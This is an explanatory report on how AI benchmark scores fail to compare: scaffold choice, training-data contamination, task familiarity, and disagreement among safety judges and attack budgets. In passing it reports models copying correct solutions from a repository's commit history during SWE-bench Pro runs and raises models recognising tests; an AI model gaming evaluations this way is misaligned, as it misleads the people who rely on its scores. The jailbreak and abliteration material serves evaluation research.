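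Some experimental evidence suggests that training ties a model to particular tools. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and then changed the tools. In the harder version of the test, they renamed the 13 tools and merged them into 5, but kept the same actions available. Agents trained with only brief tool descriptions did well with the original tools but much worse with the new ones. Agents trained with more guidance about the tools adapted better.

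Household tasks are very different from professional software work, but Liu and Han cite a similar result for coding agents, where models fine-tuned on one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A common scaffold could therefore favour a model whose developer trained it with similar tools, even if nobody designed the test to favour it.

### Experiments that cross models with scaffolds

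Several experiments from 2026 tested the same models with different scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three benchmarks, using four scaffolds that work with any model and two that developers built for their own models. Its results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 show how much the gap between two models can change depending on the scaffold.

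| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 |
| Each developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2 | 55.6 | −6.3 |

Each score comes from a single run. Claude's five-task lead with OpenHands could easily be luck, but GPT-6's 19-task lead with PI is very unlikely to be. It is safer to conclude that the gap between the models depends heavily on the scaffold than that Claude is truly better with OpenHands.

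Models did not always score highest with their developer's own scaffold. Claude did best with Claude Code on the other two benchmarks but not on this one, and GPT-6 never did best with Codex. Testing each model in its developer's product therefore shows how well the product works, but may underestimate the model's capability.

Li and colleagues traced some of the differences to how scaffolds handle failures. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent until the task runs out of time. GPT-6 protected itself by setting its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI. Kimi K3 wrote the same faulty command for an image editor under two scaffolds. The command timed out after five minutes in openJiuwen, and Kimi found the mistake and completed the task, but in PI the command never returned and Kimi scored zero.

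Some of the variation came from connection errors at the model's provider rather than from the scaffolds. These errors interrupted 25 of Kimi's 62 runs with PI on Terminal-Bench 4, and Li and colleagues counted the interrupted runs as failures. They argue that a good scaffold should cope with such errors, which is reasonable if the aim is to choose a product but less so if it is to measure Kimi's ability.

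Liu and Han found much smaller effects. They ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and also reran unchanged setups to measure how much scores vary by chance, a control that most such studies lack. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

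Even so, a few pairings of model and scaffold showed large effects. OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not let the model continue after a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

The two studies are compatible if a scaffold's effect depends on the tasks as well as the model. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, so there is plenty of time for a hanging command or a lost connection to disrupt a run. On the larger set of SWE-bench tasks, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% with all three scaffolds, so there was little room for one to score much higher than the others.

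*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that rankings based on a limited set of scaffolds stay broadly stable, because a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one and few scaffolds are built around particular models. This is plausible for models that are far apart, but it gives less support to rankings at the top of a leaderboard, where models are often separated by only a few points.

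### A worked example of two models swapping places

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview and MiniMax M3 four attempts at each of 45 SWE-bench tasks, so every score below is an average over 180 attempts.

| Scaffold | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 | DeepSeek's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 | 5.6 |
| OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 | −30.6 |

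A leaderboard that used only Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, would put DeepSeek slightly ahead. One that used only OpenCode would show MiniMax solving almost twice as many tasks. If changing the scaffold affected both models equally, DeepSeek's lead would be the same in each row. It changes by 36.1 points:

5.6 − (−30.6) ≈ 36.1

Reporting both results shows that most of that change comes from MiniMax, whose score moves by 32 points, while DeepSeek's moves by about 4. MiniMax can evidently solve many of the tasks it failed with Codex CLI, so its 30.6% score with that scaffold is a poor estimate of its ability. But 30.6% is the relevant figure for a company that has to use Codex CLI. An average of the two scaffolds, 34.2% for DeepSeek and 46.7% for MiniMax, would measure neither a model's ability nor its performance with Codex CLI.

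DeepSeek's lead with Codex CLI is only ten successful attempts out of 180, and it reverses under a different scoring rule. If a model gets credit for solving a task at least once in four attempts, MiniMax scores 55.6% with Codex CLI and DeepSeek 46.7%.

A report could also give each model's score with a common scaffold and with the scaffold that suits it best. Zhang and colleagues tried four scaffolds, and on these tasks DeepSeek did best with Codex CLI and MiniMax with OpenCode. With Codex CLI as the common scaffold, DeepSeek scored 36.1% and MiniMax 30.6%. MiniMax scored 62.8% with OpenCode, which put it ahead of DeepSeek's best score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly lucky, so choosing a scaffold requires the usual precautions for elicitation, which are to tune on separate tasks and put equal effort into every model.

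### How many scaffolds are enough?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out why adding tasks cannot make up for testing too few scaffolds. They define the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, for a ranking of models on one benchmark:

**reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))**

M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variation due to models differing in which tasks suit them, S is the same for scaffolds, and R is the remaining variation. The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(t × s) towards zero but doesn't change S/s. If S equals M, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, however many tasks the benchmark has. The limit rises to 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.8 with four.

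Hardy and colleagues applied this method to nine agent benchmarks. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were very reliable, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. For rankings of the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised these figures by no more than about 0.10. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are rough. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test, they estimated agreement between scaffolds on the order of the models at 0.151, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577.

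A ranking of fixed model-scaffold pairs is right for anyone choosing a finished product, and existing agent benchmarks can provide one. Hardy and colleagues recommend comparing the underlying models by testing each one with several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

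## Does the same test measure the same thing in models trained differently?

Developers may have prepared two models differently for a test, even if both models face the same questions with the same scaffold, machine and grader. One model's training data may have contained the questions themselves (contamination), while the other may have been trained on thousands of similar exercises (task familiarity). Both can raise a score, but using new questions removes only the advantage from contamination. A model trained on a type of task keeps its advantage on new questions of that type.

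A common check for contamination searches the training data for passages from the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take shortcuts, points out that such a search can miss paraphrased questions and datasets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Even a perfect check of this kind would not remove task familiarity. The test items came partly from Terminal-Bench, and a model trained on the 1,535 tasks has practised command-line work whether or not any of them overlap with the test.

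Developers can also steer pretraining towards a benchmark without adding its questions to the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognise the closest 10%, and keeps the top-scoring 10% of the text. This may teach a model the test's subject or only its style, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

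### How OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

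That example is ambiguous. Django's release notes are public, and knowing them helps a programmer do the job. But SWE-bench Verified is meant to test whether a model can work out a fix from a bug report, and a model that remembers the maintainers' later changes has less to work out.

OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence of contamination by using GPT-5 to question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the task's ID, the description, the real fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information appeared. Where the contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

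All three models had memorized some of the benchmark. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another fix and quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of its description and the fix, including the line numbers.

These results show that contamination occurred, but not how much it raised each model's score. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can use the audit to correct the scores. A model might also reveal something over 15 turns of questioning that it would not have used in an ordinary test. However, OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

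The flaws that OpenAI's engineers found in the tests make this kind of memory more valuable. In 35.5% of the tasks they reviewed, the tests required particular details of the solution. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems, for a total of 59.4% with serious flaws. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two, whereas a model that remembers the original fix would know to fix all three.

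OpenAI had tried to prevent such flaws when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. For the new audit, a separate team rechecked every issue the engineers raised. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training rather than better programming.

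Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorisation contributed to its own results. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, a Claude-based auditor estimated the probability that each solution was memorised. The auditor looked for copied code and distinctive comments but discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain the model's improvement. Unlike OpenAI's questioning, this approach examines what a model did in the actual test. It is less suited to cases like `edit_only`, where a model can remember one crucial fact and write the rest of the code itself.

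### Half-finished mathematics problems

Outsiders can test for memorisation without seeing any training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. They counted how often a model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly, and how often it gave the right answer despite being shown only part of the question. They repeated the test on a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, which was too new for the models to have seen.

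| Model | MATH-500: exact completion | MATH-500: correct answer | LiveMathBench: exact completion | LiveMathBench: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen's results on MATH-500 are hard to explain without memorisation. A common protocol would give both models the same 500 problems, but many of them would partly test Qwen's memory. Subtracting 54.6 points from its score would overcorrect, because Qwen could probably solve many of the memorised problems anyway.

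### Training every model for the test

Task familiarity needs a different approach, because there may be nothing in the training data to find. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed giving every model the same practice before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training but let everyone do it. The method, which later work calls train-before-test, has four steps:

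1. Choose training data for the type of task in the benchmark, without using the test items.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same amount of that data.
3. Run the benchmark on all the fine-tuned models under one protocol.
4. Compare the new scores with each other and with the scores before fine-tuning.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied it to 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They were tested on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, the second of which is a set of mathematical word problems. The practice data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

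They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, developers' reports began to describe practices such as adding instructions to the pretraining data, rewriting text as questions and answers, and choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers separated the two effects with a regression:

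**accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + error**

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is pretraining compute. Below a threshold c, models do no better than chance. Above it, α describes how quickly accuracy rises with log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is newer models' advantage over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

To check the method, the researchers also created a gap on purpose. They trained copies of older models on the task and compared them with the originals. Then they gave both groups more training on the task.

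| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal practice, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models vs older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models vs older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice vs the same models without | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with practice vs the same models without | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The remaining gaps were not statistically significant. The method can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice, and it removes the newer models' advantage just as completely.

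The second fact could mean that the newer models were better only at taking the test, or that they had real skills that the older models then learned from the practice data. The older models could well have learned some mathematics from the 600,000 mathematics examples.

For MMLU, another experiment supports the first reading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). These normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options and the harness checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain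 this lead, because the questions were the same in both formats. Switching MMLU to the cloze format also cut the newer models' lead there from 6.8 points to 0.8.

The cloze test involved no extra training, so the older models could not have caught up by learning new facts. The newer models' lead on MMLU evidently came mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions. There was no equivalent experiment for GSM8K, so there is weaker evidence that its 19-point gap came only from familiarity.

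The newer models could still be better to use despite this finding, because the regression compares models with equal pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B and took similar computing power to train, but it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

### Do benchmarks agree more after equal practice?

If uneven preparation distorts rankings, removing it should make rankings from different benchmarks more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. To avoid favouring models that suited one training setup, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that scored best on separate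 validation questions.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of pairs of models in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement also rose between benchmarks on the same subject, such as the two mathematics benchmarks, where it went from 0.55 to 0.84.

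This is useful for anyone choosing a model to fine-tune, because one benchmark better predicts how the models will rank on another. It is weaker evidence that the new rankings are more accurate. After equal practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues infer that the practice removed artificial differences between models. But it could also have removed some real differences by teaching every model a speciality that only a few had before.

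The choice of benchmarks probably helped too. Zhang and colleagues excluded six because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the results apply to benchmarks on which this kind of fine-tuning works.

### Practice with one answer

Fine-tuning every model requires suitable practice data, and the choice of data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Two evaluators who both use train-before-test could therefore disagree about the same model's score by more than the gap they wanted to correct.

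Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. It works as follows:

1. The model repeatedly attempts one question with a known answer and earns a reward when it is right. This teaches it what the task and the answer format look like.
2. The model moves on to the test questions, without their answers. It writes 32 responses to each one, and the most common answer serves as a provisional answer key. Responses that match it earn a reward.
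3. The evaluator tests the model on the same questions, this time with the real answers.

If 14 of the 32 responses to a question give the answer 7 and the others are scattered, those 14 earn the reward, even if 7 is wrong. The method therefore depends on the model giving the right answer more often than any single wrong one. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Its responses almost always matched, but its accuracy was 25%, as expected from guessing among four diagnoses.

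In published mathematics scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27.07 points. With both steps in place and every model given the same practice, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model overtook several of the fine-tuned ones. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, however, kept a consistent advantage. Their developer had trained them on a stronger model's output, a process called distillation, and this seems to have taught them something the base model could not learn from practice alone.

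One labelled question cannot teach a model much mathematics, so these results are better evidence of familiarity than results from fine-tuning on 600,000 examples. The base model must already have been able to produce most of the right answers, though not reliably on the first attempt.

The 27-point figure probably overstates the effect of familiarity. The scores before practice came from other researchers' papers and those after it came from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so some of the 27 points may be due to differences in test setup. Wu and colleagues found, for example, that Qwen base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format, which base models have not learned to follow. They concluded that much of the apparent gain from further training was adaptation to this format.

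A Llama model with 3 billion parameters shows the same problem. The published MATH500 scores were 0.6% for the base model and 50.0% for a fine-tuned version. After equal practice, they were 40.5% and 46.3%, which reduced the gap from 49.4 points to 5.8. This was mostly because the base model improved, but the fine-tuned model also lost 3.7 points. The extra practice may have harmed it, or the original paper may have used a more favourable setup.

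### Did the models just learn the test?

Wang and Heckel trained models on the test questions, so they needed to check whether the models were just adapting to those questions. They trained models on half of MATH500 (250 questions) and tested them on both halves. Scores on the unseen half were almost the same as on the training half.

That rules out much overfitting during practice, but not memorisation in pretraining, because both halves come from a benchmark that Qwen2.5 had partly memorised. Reinforcement learning may help a model retrieve what it has memorised. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score still went up, although such rewards carry no information about mathematics. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved its performance, but random rewards did not do so reliably.

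Results beyond MATH500 also support Wang and Heckel's conclusion. The gap between base and fine-tuned models was also small on average across their other benchmarks, including AIME 2025. Given the first 60% of each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not reproduce the rest of any of them word for word. The Llama results also support the conclusion, and Wu and colleagues found far less memorisation in a related Llama model. Repeating the experiment on problems written after the models' release would be a cleaner test.

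### What equal practice can and can't compare

Train-before-test is meant to make the familiarity term in the rough sum from the start of the report equal across models, so that it cancels out when their scores are compared. This works only if the training doesn't change the underlying ability, or changes it equally in every model. Fine-tuning on a large dataset is unlikely to meet that condition exactly.

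A score measured after practice describes a model that nobody has released. On Wang and Heckel's medical test, practice raised the score of Google's Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%. The higher score is relevant to a hospital that plans to train the model on its own cases, but a hospital that uses the model as released will get something closer to 21.9%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting potential alongside ordinary scores. Developers already make a similar distinction when they test safeguards. For its September 2026 models, Anthropic chose between testing Mythos 5.1, to measure underlying capability, and Fable 5.1, to match what the general public gets.

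Access is a bigger obstacle. Both forms of train-before-test change a model's weights, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy. They fairly blame the providers, but that doesn't help an evaluator who has to compare such models today. The experiments used only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much of the difference between today's leading models is due to familiarity.

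Computing time matters less, at least for small models. On GSM8K, Wang and Heckel needed 19 minutes to test a 0.6-billion-parameter model directly, about two hours with their method, and over ten hours with fine-tuning on a large dataset. Their method doesn't suit programming, however, because two correct programs can look entirely different, leaving no matching answers to count in a majority vote. They also have not tried it on agents, where familiarity with particular tools gives a model a further advantage.

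Train-before-test is poorly suited to most safety tests. Training a model before the test can remove obstacles that hide an ability, but it can also change how the model tends to behave, which is what most safety tests measure. Fine-tuning every model on good refusals, for example, would teach the behaviour the test is meant to detect, and might also make models better at recognising tests.

Majority voting would distort the result in another way. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request in 20 of 32 attempts (62.5%) and another in 12 (37.5%). Training on the majority vote would reward compliance in the first model and refusal in the second, pushing their compliance rates towards 100% and 0%. Extra training is legitimate, however, when the test is meant to elicit the capability to do something dangerous if the model's refusals failed.

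### Fresh and private questions

New questions are a more practical remedy for contamination because evaluators can use them on any model, including closed ones, without changing its weights.

| Remedy | Effect on contamination | Effect on task familiarity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh public questions | Removes it until the questions enter training data | None | Evaluators must keep replacing them |
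| Private questions | Removes it while the questions stay secret | None | Outsiders cannot easily check their quality |
| Train-before-test | Does not remove it | Makes it more equal | Changes the model and needs access to training |

Writing new questions doesn't remove the advantage of familiarity with a test, because developers can prepare models for its format. The newer models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied would probably still have outscored the older ones on new multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, as they did when ARC and HellaSwag were reformatted in that style. Changing the format as well can help, as the cloze version of MMLU did, but developers can then train for the new format. Statistical methods can flag items that favour some models, but they don't explain why those items do so.

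Private test questions can become less useful even if they never leak. *BAITBENCH* cites work on how repeated testing against the same hidden set gives the developer information about it. A team that tries 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score has fitted its choice to the hidden questions without reading any of them. Evaluators can slow this down by limiting how often a developer may run the test and replacing some of the questions.

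OpenAI recommends password-protecting public benchmark files and adding canary strings, distinctive markers that let developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. It also points to GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive.

Newer questions aren't necessarily better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When it questioned models about Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than with Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But in July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Its review with AI agents found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and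 software engineers found faults in 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit of the whole benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

Those faults don't all lower scores. In 4.1% of the tasks, according to the agents' review, the main problem was lenient tests that let incomplete solutions pass. A model that failed all the other faulty tasks and solved everything else would score about 77%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%. Either some of those other faulty tasks were solvable, or models were passing them with information that the task did not give them.

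Some models did have such information, but they got it during the test rather than from training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. The firm replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The new test contained different tasks, so the 11-point rise can't be read as the effect of removing leaked answers. Anthropic still included SWE-bench Pro in its September 2026 system card, two months after OpenAI withdrew its support for the test.

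## Why are safety scores harder to compare?

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, and programmers can usually agree on what a bug fix has to do, even when a benchmark's tests are wrong. Harmfulness has no equivalent standard, so someone has to decide which answers count as harmful, turn that decision into instructions and apply them to thousands of answers, usually with a judge model.

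Reasonable people disagree about which responses are unsafe. Suppose a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information about someone, and the model explains the risks in general terms. One scorer may count any substantive explanation as unsafe, while another may count only step-by-step instructions.

Whether a request is harmful can be as debatable as whether an answer is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. One of them asks, "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Without any attack, models in the original study gave "harmful" answers to between 31% and 52% of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and concluded that answering would clearly break it in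 one case, might break it in seven and clearly would not in two. A model could therefore get a very bad score in this category for mostly acceptable behaviour.

### Mixing five benchmarks' requests and scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much these choices matter. They took five public benchmarks that all base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies, and used each benchmark's scorer (the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold) on every benchmark's requests.

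They tested 13 open models. Four were ordinary instruction-tuned models, three were "abliterated" versions with weights edited to remove refusals, and six were popular fine-tuned models. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers marked the same answers, so chance variation in the answers cannot explain why the scorers disagreed.

The table gives the results for the requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

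| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Share of answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a policy | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.12 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer relies on ChatGLM2-6B, a small, old model, and marked nearly every answer unsafe, even on the other benchmarks' requests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models because its scores barely differed between them. The remaining scorers' unsafe rates for the same answers still range from 0.12 to 0.45.

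Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether scorers or requests matter more by holding one fixed and changing the other. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 when they swapped scorers and 0.099 when they swapped sets of requests. They appear to have excluded the outlier here as well, since it would have produced much larger spreads. Scorers mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, and the result was only borderline significant. They call it suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the judge model, its instructions and its threshold.

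JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across sets of requests, probably because it has a strict rule about specific details. But consistent results aren't necessarily accurate, since a scorer that marks everything unsafe would also be perfectly consistent.

Changing the scorer or the requests also changed the models' ranking, which was fairly stable only at the extremes. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine positions depending on the combination of requests and scorer. A safety benchmark may therefore be enough to identify a model with its refusals removed, but not to choose between two models of middling safety.

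### Some kinds of harm are easier to compare than others

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether benchmarks agree on particular kinds of harm. If two benchmarks both measure how models handle privacy, their privacy rankings should be similar, and more similar to each other than either is to the same benchmark's rankings for fraud or malware. The table compares these two kinds of agreement for six of the ten categories, using rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

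| Category | Agreement between benchmarks on this category | Agreement within a benchmark between this and other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed the test, three of them by less than 0.01, which is a negligible margin with 13 models. The categories in the bottom three rows failed by much wider margins. Two benchmarks may both report a "privacy" score, but a model's rank on one is a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

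One likely reason is that fraud is fairly concrete, whereas judgements about privacy or hate depend on context. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name, and requests under the same name can be quite different. Those differences are also part of why safety scores are hard to compare by category name.

### One judge, different mistakes

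Using the same judge for every model removes one source of disagreement, but the judge may make different mistakes on different models. This matters for attack success rates in particular. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, and it depends on the judge as follows:

**measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)**

Here h is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe models, each with a true rate of 50%. Their figures imply the following results for 100 answers from each model.

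| | Harmful answers caught, out of 50 | Harmless answers wrongly flagged, out of 50 | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 | 8 | 46% |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 60% |

The judge grades 80 of each model's 100 answers correctly, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Model B still appears 14 points less safe than Model A.

Real judges seem to make such uneven mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but this rarely happened with other models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite another in which judges overestimated attack success rates three- to fourfold, depending on the model under attack.

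An evaluator can correct the measured rate by having people label a sample of each model's answers. Rearranging the equation gives:

**true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (h − f)**

For Model B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.5. The correction needs separate labels for each model and becomes unreliable when h and f are close. It also assumes that the labellers agree on what is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model, which would at least let readers see whether a correction is necessary.

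Judges agree much more when there is an answer key. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had GPT-5.2 re-mark 200 answers from four safety benchmarks and measured its agreement with the original marks using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.93 and 0.95 on two multiple-choice tests of bias and truthfulness, but 0.49 on a test of whether models refuse the right requests, where judge models gave both sets of marks. Each figure is based on only about 50 answers, but the gap is large.

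### How many attempts does the attacker get?

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that fails once may succeed on another try. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker is allowed per request. Scores for different budgets can't be converted into each other without more data.

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, and an attacker who tries each of them once gets harmful answers to five on average. The success rate after k independent attempts is the average, across all requests, of:

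**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

where p is the chance that a single attempt at that request succeeds. The result depends on how the 5% average is spread across requests.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% for five requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

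For independent attempts, the first row is the worst case and the last is the best, so a 5% score on one attempt is compatible with anything from 5% to 99% on 100 attempts. The ranking of models can also change with the number of attempts. If ten requests always succeed against a fourth model and the rest never do, it scores 10% on both one attempt and 100. This makes it look twice as unsafe as the first model on one attempt but far safer on 100.

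Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent and their success rate could rise faster than the formula predicts. To measure how a score changes with the budget, an evaluator has to make repeated attempts at each request and keep the individual results. Without those results, an estimate of a 100-attempt score depends on assumptions about the spread.

Published comparisons sometimes allow one attack more answers per request than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack's result was selected from 392 answers per request, while the older attack had a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

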